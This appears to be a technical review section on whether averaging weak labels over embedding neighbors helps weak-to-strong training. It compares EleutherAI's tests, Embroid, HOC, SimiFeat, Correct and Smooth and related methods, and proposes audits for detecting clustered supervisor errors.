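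Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers that vary equally, and a supervisor is wrong whenever the first number is high. A linear student can easily learn this pattern of errors. But distance depends on all 1,000 numbers, so an example's nearest neighbors will have nearly random values of the first one, and the supervisor's errors will be scattered among them. If neighbors share a true class, a vote among their labels before training would remove mistakes that the student would otherwise learn.

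The reverse can happen with the small, isolated cluster of wrong labels described earlier, which a vote preserves but a simple student may correct.

Averaging can therefore help most when the student can learn the supervisor's errors but examples close together in the embedding are no more likely to share them. Burns and colleagues did not measure how the supervisor's errors were distributed among neighbors, so we can't tell from their experiment how common this case is.

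The choice of embedding also matters in the test with the weak label in the prompt. If a developer embeds the whole prompt, the added sentence may pull examples with the same weak label together, and averaging would then confirm those labels. If the developer embeds only the original question, the added sentence has no effect on the graph.

### Neighbor votes in a strong model's embedding

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran the broadest direct test in 2024. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 8B, with eight billion. The test used 25 datasets, including the 22 from Burns and colleagues, but all models were almost perfect on four, which left 21 informative ones. Performance was measured as AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With ordinary training, PGR was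 positive on all 21.

The researchers then took embeddings from the middle of the student, layer 16 of 32, before any fine-tuning. They used the weak labels of each example's 50 nearest neighbors in three ways:

- They used the neighbors' labels directly to predict the answers to test questions, without fine-tuning a student.
- They relabeled the training data with the neighbors' predictions and trained the student on the result.
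- They dropped the 10% of training examples whose weak labels disagreed most with the neighbors, and trained the student on the rest.

They repeated these tests with logistic regression instead of the neighbors. They also tried filtering with TopoFilter, which first links neighbors that have the same label and keeps the largest connected group in each class. It then removes any remaining examples whose neighbors mostly have other labels. On seven datasets, the first step alone removed more than 10% of the data.

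All of these methods did poorly compared with ordinary training. The probes sometimes beat the student on individual datasets, but they did badly on many others, with some PGR values so low that EleutherAI cut them off the chart. Using other layers or values of $k$ did not clearly help. On most datasets, the neighbor predictions got steadily worse as $k$ grew, although on a few they kept improving beyond $k = 50$.

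The vote calculation predicts the opposite when errors are scattered and the neighbors all belong to one class, since a larger $k$ then always helps. The discrepancy may arise because the supervisor's mistakes cluster, or because more distant neighbors more often have a different true label. In many of the datasets, the task is to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and an embedding that reflects topic can put right and wrong answers close together. EleutherAI measured neither property, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

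The relabeling test also averaged heavily. With 50 neighbors, an example's own weak label gets a weight of at most 2%, so the new label almost ignores the supervisor's label for that example. Filtering is gentler, but its benefit is limited. If 20% of weak labels are wrong and filtering discards 10% of the examples, all of them mislabeled, 11% of the remaining labels are still wrong.

EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks, but cautions that larger models may behave differently.

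### Smoothing within a training batch

Lang and colleagues, who smooth labels in a single step, found small gains from a much milder form of averaging. Their method, selective weak-to-strong generalization, first estimates the probability that the strong model can answer each question by itself, using a classifier trained on trusted labels from a different dataset, ARC. If that probability is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the smoothed weak label.

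The table shows accuracy with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B. The tasks are science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA).

| Training labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 88.10% | 80.85% | 81.37% |
| Smoothed weak labels | 89.86% | 82.28% | 81.36% |
| Own answers and unsmoothed weak labels | 90.23% | 83.11% | 83.12% |
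| Own answers and smoothed weak labels (full method) | 90.60% | 83.39% | 83.85% |
| Trusted labels | 93.40% | 89.91% | 89.72% |

Removing the smoothing from the full method lowered its score by 0.37 points on SciQ, 0.28 on BoolQ and 0.73 on CosmosQA. The first two rows give a cleaner comparison because neither uses the student's own answers. Between those rows, smoothing added 1.8 points on SciQ, 1.4 on BoolQ and nothing on CosmosQA. The tables include no margins of error, and differences of less than a point could easily be chance.

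This is a mild test of averaging because the neighbors' share is only 10% and the graph covers a single batch of 32 examples. In the largest training sets, which have 10,000 examples, a batch has about a 5% chance of containing any of an example's 15 nearest neighbors, so the "neighbors" are mostly whatever examples happen to be in the batch.

The average also includes the example itself. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and the example has a similarity of 0.5 to every other example in the batch. Its own label then gets 83% of the weight in the average, and the other 31 examples together contribute less than 2% of the new label.

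In the full method, some neighbors have the strong model's own answers instead of weak labels. Those answers are probably more accurate, since the method selects questions the model seems to know. Part of the gain may therefore come from better labels rather than from cancelling the supervisor's errors.

Smoothing this mild cannot correct or spread many confident mistakes. It might help just by making the labels less extreme, which can make training less sensitive to wrong labels. Averaging over random members of the batch would have tested this, but the ablations do not include it.

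### Smoothing a language model's predictions

*Embroid* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest gains. It asks language models to classify texts after seeing only a few examples, then corrects their predictions without using any more labels.

1. Embed every text with two or three different encoders, preferably ones trained on the relevant field, such as law.
2. In each embedding, average the predictions for the 10 nearest neighbors, with the two classes coded as 1 and −1. The neighborhood votes 1 if this average is above the model's average over the whole dataset, and −1 if it is below.
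3. Combine these votes with the model's original prediction, giving more weight to sources that seem more accurate.

The threshold in step 2 differs from a simple majority. Suppose half of the texts should get a "yes", but the model predicts "yes" for 80% of them. A neighborhood with 70% "yes" predictions then counts as a "no". This can correct a lean toward one answer, which a majority vote would preserve. Some of the models may have had such a lean. OPT-6.7B, for example, averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the two kinds of mistake) of only 48.2 on tasks with classes of equal size, about what guessing would achieve.

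Step 3 estimates accuracy from agreement. Let $a_i$ be twice the accuracy of source $i$ minus one, and let $\lambda_i$ be its vote. If the sources err independently given the true label, then $E[\lambda_i\lambda_j] = a_i a_j$, and three sources are enough to solve for each accuracy:

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}} .$$

If three sources are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, any two of them agree 68% of the time. Each expectation is then 0.36, which gives $a_1 = 0.6$, or the correct accuracy of 80%. But if the three sources always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%.

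### When Embroid should work

Guha and colleagues state their main condition as smoothness. An embedding $E$ is smooth if, for examples within a distance $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr\bigl(\tilde{y} = c \mid y = c,\ \|E(x) - E(\tilde{x})\| \leq \varepsilon\bigr) \geq M(\varepsilon) ,$$

where $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the true labels of $x$ and its neighbor $\tilde{x}$. This is a local form of homophily. If the model is right with probability $\beta$, a neighbor's prediction is right for the original example with probability at least

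$$b = \beta M + (1-\beta)(1-M) .$$

With $\beta = 0.8$ and $M = 0.9$, $b$ is 0.74. The probability that a majority of $k$ neighbors is right is at least $1 - e^{-2k(b-0.5)^2}$, which is 68% for $k = 10$. With a single prompt, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if this bound is above one half, which for $k = 10$ requires $b$ above about 0.69. The proof assumes that the neighbors' errors are independent given the true label, so it does not cover clustered errors.

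The researchers tested five models on up to 95 tasks, with three prompts per task.

| Model | Trials in which Embroid helped | Average gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo | 72.2% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 4.9 points |
| Bloom 7.1B | 91.2% | 10.1 points |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.2% | 11.6 points |
| GPT-JT 6B | 89.1% | 7.3 points |

Most of the gain came from the neighborhood votes rather than the accuracy estimates. GPT-JT's F1 score rose from 67.8 to 73.2 with a simple majority of the votes, and to 75.1 with the full method. Embroid helped more where the embedding was smoother, but the correlation was only 0.39, so smoothness explains about 15% of the variation between tasks.

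The tasks favored averaging. Guha and colleagues chose tasks where sentence embeddings should contain the relevant information, such as the subject of a news story or the type of a contract clause. Texts with similar embeddings will usually share such labels.

They also made Embroid fail on simulated data. They created two clusters of 500 points and gradually raised the simulated model's error rate in one of them. Embroid's accuracy fell as the errors increased, and eventually dropped below that of the uncorrected predictions. This matches the earlier calculation, in which voting overturns the remaining correct labels in a region where most labels are wrong.

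### Bias that more labels cannot remove

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that refined labels keep a bias from the weak source. In the refinement they study, a strong model sees examples with weak labels and then writes new labels. They assume that the strong model contains several "concepts", such as different personas, and that the weak labels should indicate which one to use.

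Let $q(k' \mid x)$ be the correct probability of concept $k'$ for input $x$, and let $P(k \mid x, k')$ be the probability that the strong model infers concept $k$ when the right one is $k'$. The refined labels then follow

$$q_{\text{refined}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k) \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, k') ,$$

where $p(y \mid x, k)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under concept $k$. If the strong model infers the wrong persona 10% of the time, 10% of the new labels come from that persona. Collecting more refined labels does not reduce this share. The researchers prove that training directly on the weak labels also leaves an error that does not vanish with more data.

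One experiment tested this by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the answers of four smaller models. Direct training transferred the small models' inaccuracy along with the persona. Refinement preserved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona.

A third procedure did both. It divides the strong model's own answers into clusters and trains the model on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. The weak answers only determine which cluster is used, so their mistakes never enter the training data. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an idealized version approaches the correct answer as data increase, as long as the weak labels are good enough to match each concept to the right counterpart. They do not consider it practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

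Their theorem does not cover neighbor graphs, but soft averaging has a similar limitation. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of examples at random, averaging over more neighbors brings each soft label's weight on the correct class closer to 0.7, not 1. A hard vote can remove this bias by picking the class with the most weight.

### Reward scores and reasoning steps

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) tests averaging on these scores with a method called GraphAE. The method samples eight answers for each prompt, links them according to their similarity in the reward model's final-layer embedding, and smooths the scores over these links with the low-pass filter described earlier.

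The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Smoothing raised the model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 36.3% to 42.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 34.9% to 37.6%.

Moving all scores toward the group's average barely helped, but this comparison is not very informative for GRPO. GRPO subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking all differences equally leaves its training signal almost unchanged. In a better comparison, the embeddings were mismatched with the answers, so that the graph linked unrelated answers. Training then went worse than with no smoothing, so the gains must depend on which answers count as neighbors.

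A graph built from the chatbot's own embeddings helped less than one built from the reward model's. This is evidence against a rule that the supervisor's embedding is the wrong one to use. A reward model's embedding has to reflect answer quality, so it may group answers better than a general-purpose embedding. However, the reward model had eight billion parameters, at least as many as the models it trained, so this was not a weak-to-strong experiment. Other language models judged the final answers, and they may share some of the reward model's biases.

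*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) studies labels for individual steps in models' reasoning about how suppressing one gene affects another. Several language-model supervisors judge whether each step is correct, and the majority judgment becomes the weak label. The method then averages the supervisors' level of agreement, not their labels, over the 20 most similar steps.

The steps fall into four groups, because each step is labeled "agreed" or "disputed" based on its own supervisors, and its neighborhood is labeled the same way based on the average. The table gives F1 scores on a type of cell that was not in the training data.

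| Steps used for training | Alone | Added to agreed steps in agreed neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, agreed neighborhood | 63.4 | – |
| Agreed, disputed neighborhood | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| Disputed, agreed neighborhood | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| Disputed, disputed neighborhood | 52.4 | 64.2 |

Disputed steps were more useful when there was agreement in their neighborhoods. The advantage was five points when the steps were used alone, but only about 0.4 when they were added to the most reliable steps. The groups differ in size, which may explain some of the differences. On a second task, linking genetic variants to disease, the best group to add was the one with neither kind of agreement. Chan and colleagues found that results depended on the embedding and the task, and they recommend checking neighborhoods for each task.

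As with CANE, agreement can come from a shared mistake. The supervisors also knew the correct final answer when they judged the steps, which is an unusual advantage.

*MemReward* (2026) starts from trusted labels on 20% of the data and uses a graph neural network to predict rewards for the rest. On 3,329 test questions, it correctly answered 246 that the baseline got wrong and missed 201 that the baseline got right, a net gain of 1.4 percentage points. Because the labels it spreads are true, this is evidence about filling in missing labels, not about correcting a supervisor's errors.

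### Why the results differ

Embroid's positive results and EleutherAI's negative ones are compatible, because Embroid measured how accurate the corrected labels were, while EleutherAI measured how well a student performed after training on such labels. If the student would have ignored the scattered errors anyway, removing them improves the labels without improving the student.

The supervisors also differed. Embroid corrected models that had seen only a few examples and whose predictions can change with the wording of the prompt. EleutherAI's supervisor had trained on many trusted labels, which probably removed the simplest mistakes, such as favoring one answer. Its remaining errors may reflect what a small model cannot learn, and such errors are more likely to be systematic.

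The tasks also differed. Embroid's tasks mostly involved identifying what a text was about, while many of EleutherAI's datasets required judging whether an answer was right. None of these studies measured both where a weak model's errors fall in the strong model's embedding and whether averaging helped the student, so the role of error clustering remains an inference.

Embeddings can contain information about correctness even when neighbor votes give poor results. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's embedding whether its answer was right. They trained it on trusted labels from one set of multiple-choice questions, then applied it to other sets and kept only the weak labels with the highest scores.

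With OLMo2-1B supervising OLMo2-13B, average accuracy on five datasets was 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with the selected ones and 81.2% with trusted labels. Selecting questions on which two supervisors agreed gave 76.7%. The network was less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

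## Can the failure be detected and repaired?

Without trusted labels, a developer can estimate how many scattered errors a supervisor makes and find many of them, but cannot recognize a region where the supervisor is consistently wrong. A few hundred trusted labels can show whether errors cluster. Repairing a cluster requires trusted labels close to it.

### Estimating the error rate from agreement

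When errors are scattered, the amount of disagreement between neighbors shows how common the errors are. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, used this principle to build HOC, an estimator that needs no trusted labels.

1. Find each example's two nearest neighbors in an embedding.
2. Count how often each combination of labels occurs on single examples, on pairs and on all three together.
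3. Search for the error rates and class sizes that come closest to producing those frequencies.

Suppose a share $p$ of photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, and the supervisor mislabels a fraction $e_1$ of cats and $e_2$ of dogs. The probabilities that one, two or three neighboring photographs all have the label "cat" are

$$\begin{aligned} P_1 &= p(1-e_1) + (1-p)\,e_2 ,\\ P_2 &= p(1-e_1)^2 + (1-p)\,e_2^2 ,\\ P_3 &= p(1-e_1)^3 + (1-p)\,e_2^3 . \end{aligned}$$

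Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the supervisor mislabels 40% of the cats and 10% of the dogs. If an image and its two nearest neighbors always show the same kind of animal, and their labeling errors are independent, then the image is labeled "cat" 35% of the time, the image and one neighbor are both labeled "cat" 18.5% of the time, and all three are labeled "cat" 10.9% of the time. We can calculate the error rates from these three frequencies without knowing which labels are wrong.

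HOC assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbors share a true class, that the supervisor's errors on them are independent given that class, and that the correct label is the most common one in every class. Without the last assumption, the same label frequencies would fit both a supervisor who mislabels 40% of cats and 10% of dogs and one who mislabels 90% of cats and 60% of dogs, because swapping the two classes turns one into the other. With ten classes, there are about 3.6 million such rearrangements.

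Zhu and colleagues tested HOC on CIFAR-10 with one human label per image, about 16% of them wrong. For each true class, the differences between the estimated and actual label probabilities added up to 0.097 on average, compared with about 0.32 if every label were assumed correct. Training with these estimates raised test accuracy from 83.5% to 90.6%, although a method that doesn't estimate the probabilities reached 90.4%.

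Clustered errors make HOC underestimate the noise. The earlier supervisor mislabels 60% of examples in a region with 30% of the data and 2.9% elsewhere, for an overall error rate of 20%. If both classes follow this pattern, neighbors' labels differ 18% of the time. Independent errors would produce that much disagreement at an error rate of about 10%, so HOC would estimate 10%. The poodle annotator's labels never differ between neighbors, so HOC would estimate zero. Neighbors from different classes raise the estimate, because their labels differ even when correct.

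Zhu and colleagues also ran HOC separately on 300 neighborhoods of 250 images each, relying mostly on the overall estimate for classes that were rare in a neighborhood. The average error was 0.110, only slightly higher than before. Local estimates can show where a supervisor is less reliable, but only if the correct label is in the majority there. In a neighborhood of dog photographs where 60% of the labels are "cat", HOC would treat "cat" as correct and estimate that 40% of the labels are wrong.

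### Finding individual wrong labels

Two of the same researchers went on to look for the wrong labels themselves. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, describe SimiFeat, which takes embeddings from a pretrained network and never trains on the supervisor's labels. It comes in two versions:

- The voting version flags a label that differs from the most common label among the example and its ten nearest neighbors.
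- The ranking version compares all examples with the same given label and flags those with the least support from their neighbors. HOC determines how many to flag.

The ranking score for label $j$ is $\hat{y}_j / \lVert \hat{y} \rVert$, where $\hat{y}$ lists the share of each label in the neighborhood. A label with a 40% share scores 0.55 when one other label has the remaining 60%. A label with a 34% share scores 0.59 when two others have 33% each, so a label that clearly trails one other scores lower than a label that narrowly leads two. SimiFeat repeats the procedure 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and keeps the majority result.

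The table gives results of the ranking version on the human CIFAR-10 labels.

| Source of the embedding | Neighborhoods with a single true class | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, no labels | 19% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet photographs with labels | 48% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images, no labels | 69% | 83.3% |
| CLIP (images and text) | 64% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images with correct labels | 99% | 98.4% |

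If misses and false alarms are equally common, an F1 score of 87.5% means one in eight wrong labels goes undetected and one in eight flagged labels is correct. Competing methods that trained on the noisy labels scored between 55% and 65%, but much of that gap came from the embedding. When every method used CLIP, the best competitor reached 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and scored slightly higher than SimiFeat on CIFAR-100.

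The last row suggests that human errors on CIFAR-10 rarely form local majorities, at least in that embedding. But a network trained on correct labels tends to ignore differences within a class, so it may scatter mistakes that another embedding would group together. Anyone who had all the correct labels to train such a network would also have no need for the detector.

Zhu and colleagues prove a minimum probability that the vote is correct. They multiply the share of neighborhoods with a single true class by the chance that independent votes give the right majority at the highest error rate found anywhere. Suppose that rate is 40% and four in five neighborhoods have a single true class when each has five neighbors. Using twenty neighbors then raises the minimum only if at least 53% of neighborhoods still have a single true class. If the highest error rate exceeds 50%, as it does where most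 labels are wrong, adding votes lowers the minimum.

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of the labels in 11 datasets for training harmless language models. This figure excludes any errors their search missed.

### The same labels under different truths

If every photograph in a region has the label "cat", the photographs may all show cats or all show poodles. As with the ring of twenty photographs, a method that uses only the embeddings and the labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

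The same is true when the labels are mixed. If 60% of them are "cat", the region may contain cats with a 40% error rate or dogs with a 60% error rate. We could choose between the two by assuming that the majority label is correct, but that assumption is false when averaging does harm.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give a version for a single example. Suppose the supervisor labels it positive 70% of the time. That rate fits an example that is certainly positive and a supervisor who errs 30% of the time. It also fits an ambiguous example, with a 70% chance of being positive, and a supervisor who mislabels positives 10% of the time and negatives 23.3% of the time.

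Three labels per example are provably necessary and sufficient to recover the error rates, apart from a possible swapping of classes, if the labels are informative and independent given the true class. HOC takes two of the three labels from neighbors, which is valid only if the supervisor did not make the same mistake on all three. Asking a language model three times may not help either, since Kim and colleagues found that one repeatedly mislabeled the same papers.

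### Measuring errors and subtracting them

With some trusted labels, the clustering of errors becomes useful, because an error on one example is evidence about the errors nearby. Huang, He and colleagues (2020) use this in Correct and Smooth, the method introduced in *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks*. It starts from the soft predictions $Z$ of a classifier that doesn't use the graph.

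1. On the trusted examples, calculate the error $E = Z - Y$, where $Y$ is the true label. Set the error to zero everywhere else.
2. Spread the errors over the graph with the formula of Zhou and colleagues, which gives an estimated error $\hat{E}$ for every example.
3. Subtract the estimate, scaled by a factor $s$, to get $Z - s\hat{E}$. The scaling is necessary because errors shrink as they spread. (The paper speaks of adding $\hat{E}$, but with this definition of error the correction has to be a subtraction.)
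4. Reset the trusted examples to their true labels and smooth the result over the graph.

If a weak supervisor labels a region of dogs with 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and a fraction $a$ of the labels are wrong, the average error is $a$. Subtracting $a$ from each label would bring the region's average to 0, the correct value, whether $a$ is 0.2 or 1. Smoothing would then remove the remaining scatter. A plain majority vote works only if $a$ is below one half.

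Estimating $a$ takes few trusted labels. If 60% of the region's labels are wrong and someone checks ten at random, the corrected average falls on the right side of one half as long as at least two of the ten are wrong, which happens 99.8% of the time.

In a region with a single true class, spreading the ten trusted labels would work just as well as spreading the errors. Spreading the errors works better where classes mix. Suppose a region has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the supervisor gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for cats and 0.7 for dogs, so every photograph is labeled "cat". On average, these probabilities are 0.3 too high. Subtracting 0.3 from each leaves 0.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs, so every photograph is classified correctly. Spreading the true labels evenly through the region would instead give every photograph about 0.5, whether it shows a cat or a dog.

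Huang and colleagues found a real case in a graph of US counties when predicting each county's 2016 election result from its demographics. Parts of Texas and Hawaii have demographics unlike the rest of the country, which misled the classifier. Using the classifier's known errors on neighboring counties corrected many of these predictions.

The table gives accuracy on Products, a graph of 2.4 million products in 47 categories.

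| Classifier | Alone | Smoothing only | Correct and Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, product features | 47.7% | 66.3% | 82.5% |
| Linear, product and graph features | 50.1% | 78.7% | 83.0% |
| Small neural network | 63.4% | 80.3% | 84.2% |

Using true labels after training thus added about 4 to 16 points over smoothing alone. On Arxiv, a graph of research papers, it added only 0.1 points for the neural network. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the subtraction in step 3 from that of resetting trusted labels in step 4.

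The classifiers in these tests had trained on true labels, so the tests did not involve a weak supervisor. True labels were also plentiful in the smaller datasets, covering 40% to 60% of the examples. The classifiers' errors were measured on the same examples they had trained on, which probably made those errors too small. A developer correcting a weak supervisor should measure its errors on examples it never trained on.

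### Distance from a trusted label

Pukdee and colleagues work with far fewer trusted labels. They hold these fixed and choose all other labels $f_i$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2 + \mu \sum_i (f_i - h_i)^2\right),$$

where $h_i$ is the weak label. A large $\mu$ keeps the result close to the supervisor's labels, and $\mu = 0$ gives ordinary label propagation from the trusted ones.

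A long chain of poodles shows how far one trusted label reaches. Each poodle links to the next with weight 1. The supervisor labels them all "cat", then someone checks the first and changes its label to "dog". The probability of "dog" $k$ links away is $r^k$, where $r + 1/r = 2 + \mu/2$. With $\mu = 0.1$, $r$ is 0.8, and the next four poodles get 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. The trusted label therefore corrects three poodles and leaves the rest wrong. With $\mu = 1$, $r$ is 0.5, so the nearest poodle is tied between "dog" and "cat".

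Their error bound describes the same effect for any graph. Group the examples by their distance $k$ from the nearest trusted label, up to a maximum of $l$. The average error $E_k$ at distance $k$ satisfies

$$E_k \leq O\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{m=i}^{l} c_m \prod_{j=i}^{m-1} \gamma_j\right),$$

$$c_m = \frac{s_m + \mu\, n_m a_m}{C_{\text{in}}(m) + \mu\, n_m}, \qquad \gamma_j = \frac{C_{\text{out}}(j)}{C_{\text{in}}(j) + \mu\, n_j} .$$

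- $n_m$ is the number of examples at distance $m$, and $a_m$ is the supervisor's average error on them.
- $s_m$ is the total weight of their links to examples of another true class.
- $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the weights of links leading one step toward the trusted labels and one step away from them.

The bound grows with distance because each extra step adds a term. The quantity $c_m$ is a weighted average of the graph's unreliability, $s_m/C_{\text{in}}(m)$, and the supervisor's unreliability, $a_m$, so $\mu$ should be large where the supervisor is more reliable than the graph. If most links lead back toward trusted labels, $\gamma_j$ is below 1 and errors farther out matter less. The bound holds only up to a constant, so it is useful for comparing graphs but not for predicting an error rate. It also assumes that at each distance, the examples with outward links have errors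 similar to the average.

Distance was a serious problem in practice. With 100 trusted labels, ordinary propagation reached 12% of the training examples in a set of YouTube comments, 9% in a set of text messages and 1.6% in CDR, a biomedical dataset. The rest had no path to any trusted label.

Weak labels from hand-written rules filled most of these gaps. On the YouTube comments, Snorkel, a standard tool for combining rules, produced labels that were 76.0% accurate, counting an abstention as half right. Propagating trusted labels through the graph barely changed this figure. Accuracy rose to 89.5% when Pukdee and colleagues used the trusted labels to estimate where each rule was reliable and weighted the rules accordingly. But a model trained on the resulting labels was only slightly more accurate on new comments than one trained on Snorkel's (87.8% versus 87.4%).

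### Two audits

A developer can test whether errors cluster by checking the supervisor's labels on 200 random examples and one close neighbor of each. If the supervisor mislabels 20% of examples, about 40 of the 200 will be wrong. If errors are scattered and equally common in every class, about 8 of those 40 will have a mislabeled neighbor. If the neighbors of wrong examples are wrong 60% of the time, about 24 will have one. With a cutoff of 16, the developer would mistake one case for the other less than 1% of the time.

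The comparison should be made within each true class. A supervisor who mislabels 40% of cats at random and no dogs also has an overall error rate of 20% if the classes are equally large, but a cat next to a mislabeled cat has a 40% chance of being mislabeled even though the errors don't cluster. The same 200 pairs show how often neighbors share a true class. If 180 of them do, the estimated share is 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points.

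This audit detects whether errors cluster, but not necessarily whether averaging does harm. If the overall error rate is $p$ and the correlation between neighbors' errors is $r$, the neighbor of a wrong example is wrong with probability $p + r(1-p)$. Two of the supervisors compared earlier have $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.25$, so the audit would give about 40% for both. Yet voting among many neighbors removes all of one supervisor's errors and leaves the other's error rate unchanged.

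The second audit measures harm directly. The developer runs the averaging and checks a random sample of the labels it changed. With two classes, every change either corrects a wrong label or spoils a right one, so averaging reduces the number of wrong labels exactly when more than half of the changes are right. In the net-harm example, the vote changed 1,528 labels, and 584 of those changes (38%) were right. In a sample of 100 changes, about 38 would be right, with a margin of about 10, which is enough to reject the averaging. If 55% of the changes were right, the developer would need to check nearly 400 to be confident that averaging helps.

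With more than two classes, some changes replace one wrong label with another, so the test compares how many wrong labels are corrected with how many correct labels are spoiled. CANE passed, correcting more than twice as many labels as it spoiled.

Checking the changes is more useful if they are first sorted by region. In the net-harm example, all 200 changes outside the bad region were right, but only 29% of those inside it were. Keeping the changes outside the region and undoing those inside it would reduce the number of wrong labels from 2,000 to 1,800, whereas the full vote raised it to 2,360.

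The two audits catch different failures. Averaging changes none of the poodle annotator's labels within the poodle cluster, so the second audit would never sample them. The first audit would sample them and show that the mislabeled poodles' neighbors are mislabeled too.

Both audits depend on the trusted labels being right. Chong and colleagues argue that errors in evaluation data do at least as much damage as errors in training data. If the same supervisor labels the test set, a model that has learned the supervisor's mistakes will be marked correct for repeating them.

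### Second supervisors and second embeddings

A second supervisor can replace some of the checking if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two supervisors each mislabel 20% of examples in a two-class task. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of examples, and those disagreements include 80% of the first supervisor's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 16% of examples, which include 40% of the first supervisor's errors. A developer who saw 16% disagreement and assumed the errors were independent would estimate that each supervisor is wrong about 9% of the time, rather than 20%.

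The second case is closer to what Hossain and colleagues found for language models from different companies. Liu and colleagues caution that labels from additional models will probably become dependent, because developers train the models in similar ways. A person, a rule or a program that tests the answer may be a better second supervisor than another model, even if it is less accurate overall. If the first supervisor is always wrong in some region and the second is right on 70% of the examples there, the two will disagree on that 70%.

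A second embedding works on the same principle. In the earlier example of comments about border control, voting among neighbors keeps the wrong labels when the embedding is organized by topic but corrects them when it is organized by tone. A developer who runs both votes will see them conflict on those comments and can tell which ones a person should check first. The conflict doesn't show which vote is right, since the second embedding may be mixing the true classes.

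Embeddings made without the supervisor's labels seem safer. Liu and colleagues ran HOC on CIFAR-10 with synthetic instance-dependent noise affecting 40% of the labels. The estimated probabilities were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points when the embedding came from a network trained on those labels, and by 2.9 when it was trained without labels. Two embeddings trained without labels may still group examples by the same features, and then the second adds little. Embroid, which combines votes from several embeddings, has the same weakness.

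### When nobody can check the hardest examples

All of these repairs become weaker if people can supply trusted labels only for easier examples. An audit then covers only some of the changes that averaging made. If people can judge 80% of the changes, and 60% of those are right, then between 48% and 68% of all the changes are right, so averaging could be doing either harm or good. The developer can be sure that it helps only if more than 62.5% of the checkable changes are right.

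Correct and Smooth and the method of Pukdee and colleagues can carry information from easy examples to hard ones, but only along links. Hard examples may be many links from the nearest trusted label, or have no path to one. Even over a short path, the information may be misleading, because the supervisor's errors on easy examples may differ from its errors on hard ones. For example, a supervisor might make careless slips on short programs but misunderstand long ones. Correcting for its rate of slips would not fix the errors caused by misunderstanding.

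Developers could also apply a reliability predictor like the one Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained, but that predictor worked less well when the type of task changed. The change from checkable to uncheckable examples may be just as large, and without trusted labels for the uncheckable examples, a developer cannot directly measure how well the predictor works on them.

A more cautious policy is to average only in regions where an audit has shown that it helps, and to leave the other labels unchanged or discard them. Leaving them unchanged keeps the supervisor's errors but doesn't add to them. Discarding them removes the errors but also any correct labels, which may be the only ones available for the hardest part of the task.
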